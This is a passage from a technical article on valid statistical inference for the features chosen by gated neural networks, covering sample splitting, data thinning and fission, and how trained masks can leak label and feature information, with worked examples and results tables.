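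Another weakness of the split was that the model had been trained on both halves. A flexible model fits the noise in its training labels, so its outputs for those rows differ systematically from its outputs for new ones. In the extreme case, a model that has memorized its training labels returns them unchanged, so a regression on its outputs is a regression on the labels. The result is weak evidence of what the model would output for other patients.

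Shida and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the original method had treated the screened set as fixed and that the revised one offers no finite-sample guarantees adjusted for selection. The revision, *φ-Table*, likewise describes its intervals and p-values as nominal, and says that a fuller treatment would need selective inference or resampling to account for the SHAP ranking. Shida and colleagues' own test uses measured outcomes as its response, which provide a source for the noise it assumes.

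*φ-Table* also changes where the randomness comes from. Its theory assumes that the inputs are an independent random sample, defines the target as the best linear approximation to the model's output over the population, and uses a version of the sandwich standard error. This removes the contradiction about noise. The selection problem remains because the theory treats the chosen features as fixed, but the procedure chooses them from the same sample used for the regression.

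The omission may do little harm when the ranking is clear. Kim and colleagues trained random forests on seven real datasets with artificial outcomes and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of features, 30 times on each. The intervals contained the reference coefficients 97% to 100% of the time on six of the datasets, but only 75% of the time on California housing data. This check is probably lenient, because the reference coefficients came from the full sample, which would include the rows used for the intervals. Selection may not be the cause of the poor California result, since the linear approximation was also much less reliable there.

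Another of their tables, from a model trained on the actual California house prices, shows that a valid interval can include zero even for an important feature. Average occupancy had the second-highest SHAP importance, but its coefficient was −0.028, with a 95% interval from −0.122 to 0.066. A feature can affect a model's output strongly and still have a slope near zero, as x does when the output is |x|. Kim and colleagues suggest making separate tables for subgroups when one line is too crude a summary. This may well reveal a clear slope in each subgroup, but each slope would describe only that subgroup. If the analyst chose the subgroups after looking at the outputs, that choice would need its own correction.

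The same questions arise when an analyst averages a frozen gate's masks over 100 patients, picks the genes with the highest averages and regresses the model's output on them for the same patients. Although the gate is frozen, another 100 patients might have produced a different list of genes. If the analyst instead regresses the patients' measured outcomes on those genes, and the gate never used those outcomes, the list depends only on θ and the inputs. An ordinary interval is then valid given the inputs, even though the analyst chose and tested the genes on the same patients.

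## Obtaining independence by holding data back or adding noise

Ordinary intervals are valid for a frozen gate on fresh data, but many analysts have only one dataset. They can still get valid intervals by training the gate on part of the dataset's information and testing on the rest. The simplest way is to hold back some of the rows. Another is to add noise to every outcome so that each one yields two independent readings. Both methods work for any gate, but they make the intervals wider, and the gate tested may differ from the one people use.

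### Splitting the rows

In sample splitting, the analyst divides the rows at random, trains the gate and predictor on one part and computes ordinary intervals on the other. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, trace the idea to at least 1975. They justify it by imagining that the training rows arrived first, so that the question had already been chosen when the held-out rows came in. Geneticists do much the same when they use one group of people to find promising places in the genome and another to confirm them.

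This argument holds however the gate works, because splitting requires only that the held-out rows be independent of the training rows. It needs no description of the selection event or list of possible choices. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues, 2016) points out that analysts plot data, remove outliers and compare models before settling on one. Its large-sample guarantees hold for all such procedures at once and do not assume a linear relationship. For linear models with normal noise, *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Lin, 2025) proves a version that is exact at any sample size.

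If the gate in the pure-noise example trains on 500 of the 1,000 people, about 100 held-out people remain in each of the five cells. Testing on them reduces the false-alarm rate in each cell to 5%, but the chance of at least one false alarm among the five is still 23%, because splitting does not correct for running five tests. Fithian and colleagues defend controlling only the error rate of each test, conditional on that test having been chosen. If every research group in a field did this, about 5% of the true null hypotheses tested across the field would be rejected, without the groups having to coordinate. Keeping the chance of any false alarm among the five tests at 5% requires raising the threshold from 1.96 to 2.57.

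The following comparison of this threshold with PoSI's is a new calculation. Standard errors from half the rows are √2 times as large as those from all the rows, so the split intervals extend 2.57 × √2, or 3.63, full-data standard errors to each side. PoSI uses all the rows, and its intervals extend only 3.28 standard errors when the cell borders are fixed. In that case, splitting gives narrower intervals only if less than about 39% of the rows go to training. But if the borders can depend on the labels without restriction, the PoSI threshold is at least 20, while the split intervals still extend 3.63 full-data standard errors for cells of the same size.

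Splitting by rows does not work for every question about groups. Neufeld and colleagues explain in their review that it fails for clustering because the held-out observations have no cluster labels, and assigning them to clusters uses the same measurements being tested. A gate avoids this problem when the test is about the outcome, because it can place held-out people in gate cells using only their inputs. The problem returns if the analyst tests whether a gene's activity differs between two gate cells that the gate separates using that gene.

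### Splitting each outcome

Data thinning divides every outcome into two parts instead of dividing the rows. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, give a recipe for several families of distributions. For an outcome Y that is normal with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², the analyst chooses a share ε between zero and one, draws a random number ζ and computes

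Y_train = εY + ζ, where ζ is normal with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ²

Y_test = Y − Y_train = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The gate learns from Y_train, and the analyst tests its choices on Y_test. Suppose σ² is 1 and ε is one half, so ζ has variance 0.25. If a patient's outcome is 3.0 and the computer draws ζ = 0.4, the training part is 1.9 and the test part is 1.1. Both parts contain half of Y, which contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 to their covariance. ζ is added to one part and subtracted from the other, which contributes −0.25. The covariance is therefore zero, and because the two parts are jointly normal, they are independent.

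Each part has mean μ/2 and variance 0.5. Doubling the test part gives an estimate of μ with variance 2, twice that of the original outcome, so thinning into equal parts loses as much precision as holding back half the rows. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that sample splitting and thinning are special cases of one general method. In simulations with 100 similar observations and 20 features, the two performed almost identically. Thinning did better when the data had 42 observations and one extreme row contained most of the information, because sample splitting must put that whole row in one part.

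Thinning requires the analyst to know the noise variance, which *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) treats as a practical obstacle. If the analyst uses σ̃² instead of the true variance σ², the covariance of the two parts is ε(1 − ε)(σ² − σ̃²). When ε is one half and the assumed variance is half the true one, the parts have a correlation of one third. In the pure-noise gate, each cell's pick would then be falsely significant about 8.5% of the time, even with a correct standard error for the test part.

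Thinning also depends on the distribution of the data. The review by Neufeld and colleagues applied thinning to gene counts from 1,000 blood cells of a single type, where few genes should differ between clusters. The p-values were better than those from double dipping but still too small, probably because the counts did not follow the assumed distributions. Thinning is impossible for yes-or-no labels and for labels that assign each case to one of several categories, such as the four breast cancer subtypes.

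### Fission and carving

*Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2021) allows the two parts to be dependent, provided that the analyst knows the distribution of the second part given the first. This makes it possible to use yes-or-no labels. The analyst could flip each label with probability 0.2 and train the gate on the resulting noisy labels. If half of all people have the label "yes", a person whose noisy label is "yes" has a true label of "yes" with probability 0.8, so the true label still contains randomness for a test to use. The test must account for the flipping, which standard software does not do. *Discussion of "Data fission"* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for logistic regression, and suggests dependent fission as a remedy when the distribution assumed for thinning is wrong.

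In data carving, which Fithian and colleagues introduced, the analyst trains on some of the rows but tests on all of them, conditioning on the selection made from the training rows. Carving is usually more powerful than sample splitting because it uses the information left in the training rows after selection, which splitting discards. But the analyst has to describe the selection event for the training rows, and for a jointly trained gate this is as hard as describing it for the full data.

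### Selection that depends only weakly on the data

An analyst can also use all the data for both selection and inference if the selection depends only weakly on the data. Zrnic and Jordan measure this dependence in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (2020) with an idea from differential privacy, the theory of publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. They imagine someone who knows the selection method and the data's distribution but not the data itself, and guesses what the method will select. In the simplest case, a method is η-stable if, for nearly every dataset, it is at most e^η times as likely to make any given choice as the guesser is.

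The guess is independent of the data, so an ordinary interval for the guessed target misses it at the stated error rate. Using the real selection instead can multiply that rate by at most e^η, so dividing the allowed error rate by e^η in advance restores the guarantee. With η = 1, a 95% interval must be computed with an error rate of 5%/2.72, or 1.8%, which widens it from 1.96 to 2.36 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

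Most selection methods become stable only when the analyst adds noise to them. In one fixed cell of the pure-noise example, with ten features and η at 1, Zrnic and Jordan's formula gives a multiplier of 2.60 when half of the permitted error is set aside for datasets in which the stability bound fails. The PoSI multiplier for the same cell is 2.80. To get this small reduction, the analyst has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 8.6 to each feature's t-statistic before picking the largest. The largest of the ten noise terms would have an average size of about 18, so only a feature with a very large effect would be picked reliably. Zrnic and Jordan also had to modify the lasso to make it stable. A jointly trained gate would need its own bound on η, and there appears to be none.

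In Zrnic and Jordan's simulations, with 50 observations and up to 200 features, their method picked better features than sample splitting when both gave equally wide intervals. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, reached a result less favourable to widening, using a different comparison. They held the noisy selection fixed and compared the widths of intervals from widening with those from fission, thinning and conditional tests after noisy selection. They did not include sample splitting among the alternatives.

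When the target was the largest of several means, Perry and colleagues found that the fission intervals were narrower than the stability intervals at every sample size and noise level they tried. When the target was the feature most correlated with the outcome, the conditional intervals were narrower in most settings. They also calculated the narrowest widened interval that could achieve the required coverage, which no analyst could compute without knowing the true means. This ideal interval was still wider than the fission interval for the largest mean, but narrower than the conditional interval for the most correlated feature. For the lasso, they compared only the ideal interval with thinning, and thinning often gave the narrower interval.

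Widening is inefficient because it leaves the interval centred on an estimate that selection has inflated. Suppose 100 candidates have equal true means, and the analyst adds noise with the same variance as the measurements before picking the highest result. The chosen candidate's original measurement is then on average about 1.8 standard deviations too high. A widened interval must extend far enough down to offset this bias, and it extends just as far up, where the true mean is unlikely to be. Thinning produces a new estimate without this bias.

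### The gate that was tested and the gate in use

Developers often train a model on part of the data, check it on the rest and then retrain it on everything before release. Intervals computed at the checking stage describe the gate from before retraining, which nobody uses. Rinaldo and colleagues note that their intervals are for parameters "based on half the data". Retraining matters less for a method that chooses one set of features, because the coefficient of age in a regression on age and income is the same quantity whichever rows led to that choice. A retrained gate has different cells, so the slope within one of them is a different quantity. In the pure-noise example, even if the cell borders were fixed, gates trained on separate halves would choose the same feature for a given cell only one time in ten.

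The developer could release the gate trained on half the data, but its predictions would probably be worse. Rinaldo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accurate inference and accurate prediction. The developer could instead train on all the data, freeze the gate and collect inputs from new patients for evaluation. No claim about the deployed gate requires retraining it, and the new patients need recorded outcomes only if the claim is about the model's errors or about the disease.

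Retraining is appropriate when the claim is about the training method. For example, to learn how often this kind of gate finds a feature that matters, a researcher could train it on many different samples. Cross-validation, which trains a model several times and tests each version on the rows it did not use, also evaluates the method rather than any one gate. Lin reduces the influence of a single random split by combining the intervals from many splits. This works because every split estimates the same coefficient, whereas a gate's cells would change from split to split. Thinning also changes the gate, because it trains the gate on noisier outcomes.

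### One patient has only one row

Neufeld and colleagues note in their thinning paper that sample splitting cannot support conclusions about individual observations. This doesn't matter for a claim that the model relies on a feature for one patient, because the analyst can check that by rerunning the model. But some claims about a single input do involve noise. Suppose the café's thermometer reads 19°C, with a measurement error of standard deviation 1°C, the gate chooses the cold-weather mask, and we want to know whether the true temperature was below 20°C. The reading that led to the mask is also the only evidence about that day's temperature, so readings from other days cannot help.

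Thinning can divide the one reading into two, but the gate then receives a noisier reading than the original. With an even division, the gate's half, scaled back up to degrees, is 19°C plus extra noise with a standard deviation of 1°C. It would be 20°C or higher 16% of the time, and the gate would then choose the warm-weather mask, so the test would be based on a choice the gate did not make on the real reading. Giving the gate 90% of the information reduces this chance to about 0.1%, but the test's part then measures the temperature with a standard deviation of 3.2°C. The conditional tests for neural networks leave the input intact, which is a reason to prefer them here.

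### Cells with few people

Splitting can also leave a rare gate cell with no held-out rows. In the review's simulation of regression trees, this happened to a region in some splits, and its interval ran from minus infinity to infinity. Thinning always gave finite intervals because every row contributed to both selection and inference.

The breast cancer gate kept only the nodes ratio for 1.2% of patients, or 12 in 1,000. If the analyst holds back 200 of those 1,000 at random, the held-out set will include two or three of the 12 on average, and there is a 7% chance that it will include none. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between a feature and the outcome four times out of five takes about 85 people, so the analyst would need roughly 7,100 held-out patients to find enough in this group.

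However, they do not all need outcomes. The analyst can run a frozen gate on patients without recorded outcomes, then follow up only those in the rare cell. This choice uses only the inputs, so the ordinary interval remains valid given the inputs. The approach is practical where records are plentiful and follow-up is expensive. If records are scarce, the analyst can merge small cells by a rule that ignores the test outcomes, but the interval then describes the merged group.

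## Masks that carry information about the features they hide

Holding back data gives valid tests of a gate's choices, but it does not change how the trained model uses its masks. When a gate and a predictor train together, they can learn to use the mask as a code. The gate computes something useful for the prediction from the whole input and encodes it in the choice of which features to keep. The values of those features may then hardly matter, even though the predictor receives no others.

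### One pixel per digit

The best-known demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to keep a single pixel of each image, and its predictor identified the right digit 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that received all 784 pixels. No single pixel's value can distinguish ten digits, but the gate receives the whole image. It can recognize a seven and then keep a pixel, even a black one in the background, that it never keeps for any other digit. The predictor then only has to learn which pixels go with which digit.

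The training objective rewards masks that carry information about the features they hide. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features determine the class without noise, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best gate under a penalty on kept features never keeps more than one feature per input. When the labels are noisy, the mask can encode a probability instead of a class. Twenty features allow about a million masks, and the predictor can assign a different probability to each.

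To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues used a second predictor, EVAL-X, that could not learn it. They trained EVAL-X on inputs with each feature hidden or kept by coin toss. These masks carry no information, so EVAL-X learns to predict from the kept values alone. It must not train on the gate's own masks because, according to *Don't be fooled* (2023), a retrained model can give high scores to methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed features.

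| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is about what a model would get by answering "1" for every image. The same pattern appeared in chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the regions that four methods had kept in 50 of these X-rays, and L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own remedy, whose predictor also trains on random masks, averaged 1.08.

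### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define the problem exactly. Let x_S be the values that mask S keeps. A gate has no label leakage if, for every mask and every set of kept values that can occur,

P( y | x_S ) = P( y | x_S, and the gate chose S )

It has no feature leakage if the same holds for the features it drops:

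P( dropped values | x_S ) = P( dropped values | x_S, and the gate chose S )

The left-hand sides describe what someone could infer from these values if they had picked the features at random, while the right-hand sides take into account that the gate picked them.

Oosterhuis and colleagues give an example with two independent features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label y = x₁ + x₂.

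| x₁ | x₂ | y | What the gate keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x₂ = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x₂ = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Someone who knows only that x₂ is 1 cannot tell the first row from the second, so y is equally likely to be 1 or 2. But the gate keeps x₂ with the value 1 only in the second row, so anyone who knows the gate's rule can conclude that y is 1, which is label leakage, and that x₁ is 0, which is feature leakage. An empty mask also reveals the label, because it always means that y is 0. The predictor is right every time, although the gate keeps only three of the eight values in the table. Without leakage, perfect prediction would require both features in every row.

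Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a gate has no leakage exactly when the probability of each mask depends only on the values it keeps. Bayes' rule shows why:

P( y, dropped values | x_S, gate chose S ) = P( y, dropped values | x_S ) × P( gate chose S | x, y ) / P( gate chose S | x_S )

The fraction on the right measures how much the gate's choice changes the probabilities. In the second row of the table, the gate is certain to keep only x₂. Among all cases with x₂ = 1, it keeps only x₂ half the time. The fraction is therefore 1/0.5 = 2, which raises the probability of that row from one half to one. If the probability of the mask depends only on the kept values, the fraction is always 1 and the mask adds no information about the hidden features beyond what the kept values give.

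This is condition (d) of the four kinds of independence. It does not affect coverage, but it does affect whether the model uses only the selected features. If a gate has no leakage and its masks involve no random draws, a dropped feature can take any value that could occur alongside the kept ones without changing the mask or the output. This does not cover changes that make duplicate features disagree. For example, a gate that keeps height in centimetres but bases its choice on height in inches has no leakage, because the centimetres already reveal the inches, but changing only the inches could still change the mask.

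### The same fraction in selective inference

Conditional selective inference uses the same fraction. In the test of a winner whose runner-up measured 2.3, the truncated normal distribution is the ordinary normal distribution multiplied by the probability of selection at each value (zero below 2.3 and one above) and divided by the overall probability of selection. Both calculations compare a distribution with the same distribution given that the selection was made, and the two distributions agree only if the selection does not depend on the unknown quantity. This parallel is not in Oosterhuis and colleagues' paper, but comes from comparing their definitions with those of selective inference.

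Their theorem also matches a condition from the statistics of missing data, although they do not mention the connection. In 1976, Donald Rubin introduced the term "missing at random" for records in which the probability of a pattern of gaps depends only on the recorded values. The condition holds if doctors decide whether to order a second test based only on the recorded result of the first. It fails if people with high incomes tend to leave the income question blank, because a blank is then evidence about the missing number. If we treat the features a gate drops as missing values, the gate has no leakage exactly when they are missing at random.

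The parallel with selective inference is limited because a different person makes the mistake. In selective inference, an analyst who ignores selection uses the wrong distribution, the one on the left of the definitions. A jointly trained predictor learns the distribution on the right, which is why it predicts so well, but a person reading the mask can mistakenly assume that the kept values account for the prediction.

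Fresh data do not remove leakage either. If we freeze the gate in the four-row example and apply it to a million new cases, y is still 1 whenever the gate keeps only x₂ and x₂ is 1. The leakage comes from the gate's rule and the distribution of the inputs, not from noise in the sample. Conversely, a procedure that uses the labels to pick one feature for every input has no leakage, because its mask never varies, but testing that feature on the same labels is double dipping.

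Oosterhuis and colleagues demonstrated leakage in an experiment with no sampling error at all. They used ten features, each 0 or 1, and trained and evaluated each method on all 1,024 possible inputs. The label was an exact function of the features:

y = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)²

L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all had lower error than the calculated minimum for a gate that keeps the same average number of features without leakage. TabNet predicted perfectly from only two features, even though the label depends on all ten. A selective test would have had nothing to correct, since the data contained no noise and the sample was the whole population.

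### Gates that hide the switch feature

A code is especially useful for switch features, because the gate can use the mask to indicate which case applies, as in the café. Ellinson and colleagues measured how often this happens on three simulated datasets, Syn4, Syn5 and Syn6, adapted from earlier work on these gates. Each has eleven independent standard normal features and a yes-or-no label that is "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^U). U follows one of three formulas:

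- A = X₁X₂
- B = X₃² + X₄² + X₅² + X₆² − 4
- C = −10 sin(0.2X₇) + |X₈| + X₉ + e^(−X₁₀) − 2.4

The sign of X₁₁ determines which formula applies. Syn4 uses A when X₁₁ is negative and B otherwise, Syn5 uses A and C, and Syn6 uses B and C. X₁₁ is therefore relevant in every case, so a correct mask always includes it.

The gate can select fewer features in the same way here by dropping X₁₁ whenever it is negative. Ellinson and colleagues prove that such a gate and predictor can achieve a miss rate equal to the probability of the switch feature's most common range, which is 50% here. They trained each method 20 times on 10,000 cases and tested it on another 10,000. INVASE kept X₁₁ in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X and their own method, Hide&Seek, had medians of 100%.

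INVASE's 51% is weak confirmation of the theory, because 50% isn't the highest miss rate a gate can achieve. The two formulas in each dataset use different features, so a gate could drop X₁₁ every time, like temperature in the café. INVASE's rate also varies widely. In single runs with correlated features, it kept X₁₁ in anywhere from 5.9% to 84.4% of cases. INVASE found almost all the other relevant features, which is better evidence of leakage. If it had also kept X₁₁ every time, it would have found at least 99.8% of the relevant features in each dataset.

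L2X's result is harder to interpret because L2X may have failed to keep X₁₁ mostly through poor selection. It had to keep five of the eleven features, and five chosen at random would include X₁₁ 45% of the time. On Syn4 it selected 44% of the relevant features, no more than random choice would.

### A predictor trained on random masks

REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, which prevents the predictor from learning a code. The gate then learns to choose masks that let this predictor perform well. If the gate drops X₁₁, the predictor has no way to determine which formula applies, so training encourages the gate to keep it.

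Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as free of leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues' experiment shows that it leaks. The four-row example shows how a gate can leak information to a predictor that has not learned any code, although this calculation is not in their paper. Suppose the predictor minimizes squared error and has learned the correct average for every subset of features. It predicts 1 if it receives no features, 1.5 if it receives a single feature equal to 1, 0.5 if it receives a single feature equal to 0, and the exact sum if it receives both.

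The gate receives both features before choosing which to keep. When they differ, y is 1, so keeping neither gives a perfect prediction with no penalty. When they are equal, keeping both is best if the penalty is below 0.25 per feature. Every prediction is then exact, although the gate keeps only half the values, and an empty mask always means that y is 1. The predictions are exact because the gate chooses the subset from which the predictor's ordinary guess happens to be correct.

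*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes the same trick with film reviews. In one review, the writer calls their day terrible and the movie "not great". The gate bases its choice on the verdict on the movie but keeps the word "terrible", because that word usually accompanies a bad review. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this weakness by choosing words according to how strongly they were associated with the predicted label. At explanation lengths from 10 to 100, the chosen words scored above the cutoff for detecting encoding with EVAL-X.

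REAL-X's perfect record on the switch feature also depends on how many features it may keep. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature in a simulation, it kept the feature the switch pointed to and dropped the switch itself for at least 80% of inputs. In a task with images of cats and dogs, where a colour patch determined which animal picture counted, it did the same for every image. Another weakness is that the predictor must handle every subset of features. Eleven features have 2,048 subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number.

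Even a predictor with no trainable parameters can use information about the class that the gate encodes in the mask. In *ProtoGate*, Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2024) use a predictor that finds the masked training cases most similar to the masked new case and predicts their most common class. They argue that it cannot adapt to the gate. But because the gate also masks the training cases, the predictor can match masks as well as values. Suppose two irrelevant features are close to 5 in every case. If the gate keeps only the first for one class and only the second for the other, the masked cases lie near (5, 0) and (0, 5), and a new case's nearest neighbours belong to its own class. The training objective rewards the gate for grouping cases this way.

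### Random draws in place of zeros

Hide&Seek trains the gate and predictor together and relies on blending in random values to prevent leakage. A predictor can easily learn that a temperature of exactly zero means "dropped", but a random temperature looks like any other. Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the gate drops features completely and the replacements come from the distribution of the dropped features given the kept ones. The predictor's input would then have the same distribution as real data.

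In practice, Hide&Seek draws each replacement value separately and ignores correlations, because the joint distribution is hard to model. The predictor might therefore recognize replacements that do not fit the other values. This did not seem to happen in the Hide&Seek experiments, where the gate kept the switch feature in 99.4% of cases even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9.

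The theoretical argument has a larger gap, because Ellinson and colleagues treat the mask as fixed. They acknowledge that the guarantee for knockoffs, another kind of replacement, fails when the data determine the mask. The same objection applies to their main argument, as an invented example shows. A test result is abnormal (1) in 10% of patients and normal (0) in the rest, and the label equals the result. The loss is squared error, and the penalty for keeping the result is 0.1.

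| Gate | Prediction error | Average penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the result | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Never keeps it | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Keeps it only if abnormal | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.057 |

With the gate in the last row, the predictor receives an abnormal result for 19% of patients. The result is real for 10% of all patients, and for the other 9% it is a random replacement for a normal one. The predictor's best guess is therefore 10/19, or 0.53, when it receives an abnormal result, and zero when it receives a normal one. This gate has the lowest total, but its mask completely reveals the hidden result because the gate drops only normal results. The replacements meet Ellinson and colleagues' ideal condition because there are no other features they could correlate with.

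If half the patients had abnormal results, this gate would not have the lowest total at any penalty. The switch feature in Syn4 to Syn6 also divides the cases evenly. A dataset where one case is rare might therefore be a harder test for Hide&Seek.

### Choosing features without looking ahead

Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, prevents leakage by controlling what the gate can read. It starts with every feature hidden and reveals one or more. After reading their values, it either stops or reveals more, and it may not drop a feature it has already read. The predictor then uses all the revealed features. Because no decision depends on a feature that is still hidden, the mask cannot carry information about that feature. In the café example, SUWR would have to read the temperature before using it to choose between drinks, and the temperature would then stay in the mask.

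On Oosterhuis and colleagues' versions of Syn4 to Syn6, SUWR always kept the switch feature and predicted best on new data. Its AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, was 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896 on the three datasets, compared with 0.792, 0.791 and 0.877 for the best of L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X on each. They suggest that leakage gives a model more ways to overfit. If so, a code may make double dipping worse, because the gate can also use it to fit noise in the training labels.

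SUWR has to run the gate once per step, which is slow when there are many features. It also has to keep features that turn out to be useless. On Syn4, 20% of the features it kept were irrelevant, compared with about 10% for INVASE.

Another drawback of SUWR is that it makes its first choice with the same probabilities for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that a gate that keeps exactly one feature must either do the same or leak, if every combination of feature values is possible. Without leakage, the probability of keeping a feature can depend only on that feature's value. Changing one value can therefore change only one of these probabilities, but they must add up to one for every input, so each must be constant. This probably explains why REAL-X leaked when Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature.

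Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that, when every combination of values is possible, all gates without leakage are equivalent to a step-by-step method like theirs. The following counterexample, which is not in their paper, disproves this. Three features, each 0 or 1, form a circle in which x₁ follows x₃. If all three are equal, the gate keeps them all. Otherwise, exactly one 0 comes just before a 1 in the circle, and the gate keeps those two features.

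For the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), for example, the gate keeps x₁ and x₂. Its choice reveals nothing about x₃ because it is the same for either value. No method that reads features one at a time and keeps every feature it reads could produce the gate's masks, because whichever feature it read first, the gate drops that feature for some inputs. A gate can therefore read the whole input without leaking information about the features it hides, as long as the values it keeps determine its choice.

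### Measuring how much a mask encodes

Under Puli and colleagues' definition, which concerns only the label, a gate is encoding if the label still depends on whether the gate chose this mask once the kept values are known. For a gate that reads only the input, this amounts to label leakage. The definition excludes feature leakage that has no bearing on the label, such as a mask that reveals a patient's hair colour when the label is a heart condition. It suits a reader who wants to know whether the kept values account for the prediction, while Oosterhuis and colleagues' stricter definition also suits one who wants to know why the gate chose the mask.

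Puli and colleagues prove that encoding requires two conditions. The kept values must not determine whether the gate chooses this mask, and the label's distribution given those values must differ between cases where the gate chooses the mask and cases where it doesn't. The four-row example meets both. When x₂ is 1, the gate keeps x₂ alone in half the cases, and y is 1 in those cases and 2 in the others.

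They use this definition to examine EVAL-X in an example with three fair coins, a, b and c, each showing 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label copies a with probability 0.9 and is otherwise the opposite of a. If c is 0, it copies b in the same way. A gate that keeps only the relevant one of a and b is encoding, because its choice reveals c. EVAL-X scores a gate by the average log-probability the evaluator gives the true label. Its scores for three gates, calculated from their formula, are as follows.

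| Gate | Encoding? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps c and the relevant coin | No | −0.33 |
| Keeps only the relevant coin | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always keeps only a | No | −0.61 |

A non-encoding gate scores highest, and Puli and colleagues prove that this is always true when a gate can keep any number of features. But if the gate can keep only one feature, the encoding gate scores higher than the one that always keeps feature a. Limits on the number of kept features are common because people usually want short explanations.

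Puli and colleagues' alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a multiple of the mutual information between the label and the gate's choice, given the kept values. This mutual information is zero only if the gate is not encoding. For the encoding gate in the table, it is about 0.10, so with their multiplier of 20 the gate's score falls to about −2.5. Predicting the label without any features scores −0.69 here, and a gate that is not encoding cannot score below that, so any gate that does must be encoding.

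They also applied STRIPE-X to explanations from a language model, Llama 3. They gave it short texts containing one adjective about the writer's day and another about a movie. The second sentence either ended the text or was an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They prompted the model to judge the sentiment about the movie and select all the words behind its choice. For more than 70% of the data, it selected the correct adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective was correct. The explanations scored −2.78, again well below −0.69.

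In practice, STRIPE-X depends on two further models, one that predicts the label from any subset of features and one that predicts the gate's choice from the kept values, with and without the label. Errors in these models can falsely suggest encoding or hide it. Puli and colleagues chose the multiplier of 20 because it separated the encoding and non-encoding cases they already knew, so the score has no known false-alarm rate. They mention conditional independence tests as another way to detect encoding. Such a test could control false alarms if an analyst applied it to a frozen gate on fresh data.

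## Testing the gate's choice by removing or replacing features

The most direct way to learn which features a gated model relies on is to alter or remove one and measure the effect. An analyst can change the feature's values in the trained model to test whether that model uses it, or delete the feature and retrain to test whether a model can be trained to perform as well without it. Both are forms of ablation, but their results can disagree.

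Replacing a feature's values and removing the feature can give different results when another feature carries the same information. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, standardized height has variance one, and the label is standardized height plus noise of variance 0.25. A model that uses only the centimetre column has a mean squared error of 0.25. Giving each person the centimetre value of another person chosen at random raises the error to 2.25. Deleting the column and retraining leaves the error at 0.25, because the new model uses inches instead.

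In a gated model, the changed input has to pass through the gate as well as the predictor. Zeroing a kept feature just before the predictor can produce a mask that the gate would never choose, which can distort the output if the predictor relies on information encoded in the mask.

### Gate weights compared with retraining

In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues compared a gate's weights with the results of retraining. They simulated EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, from a standard model of a column of cortex. They trained a neural network to infer four of the model's settings, such as the strength of its connections, from each recording. The network received seven summary statistics, each computed at five electrodes.

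The gate was a small network trained jointly with the rest of the model. It multiplied each statistic by a weight between zero and one that could vary between recordings. The weights were independent in the sigmoid version and summed to one in the softmax version. Deshmukh and colleagues trained every configuration with nine random seeds and tested it on 250 new recordings per seed. They scored a statistic's importance to the gate by multiplying its weight by its absolute standardized value and averaging over recordings. For comparison, they retrained from scratch without each statistic in turn and measured the fall in R² for the four settings.

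| Statistic | Fall in R² without it | Rank, sigmoid gate | Rank, softmax gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 5 | 3 |

The rank correlation between gate and ablation, averaged over seeds, was −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate, and it was negative for every seed. The two gates agreed fairly well with each other (correlation 0.64). Poor training cannot explain the result, because R² was 0.791 without a gate, 0.792 with the sigmoid gate and 0.761 with the softmax gate.

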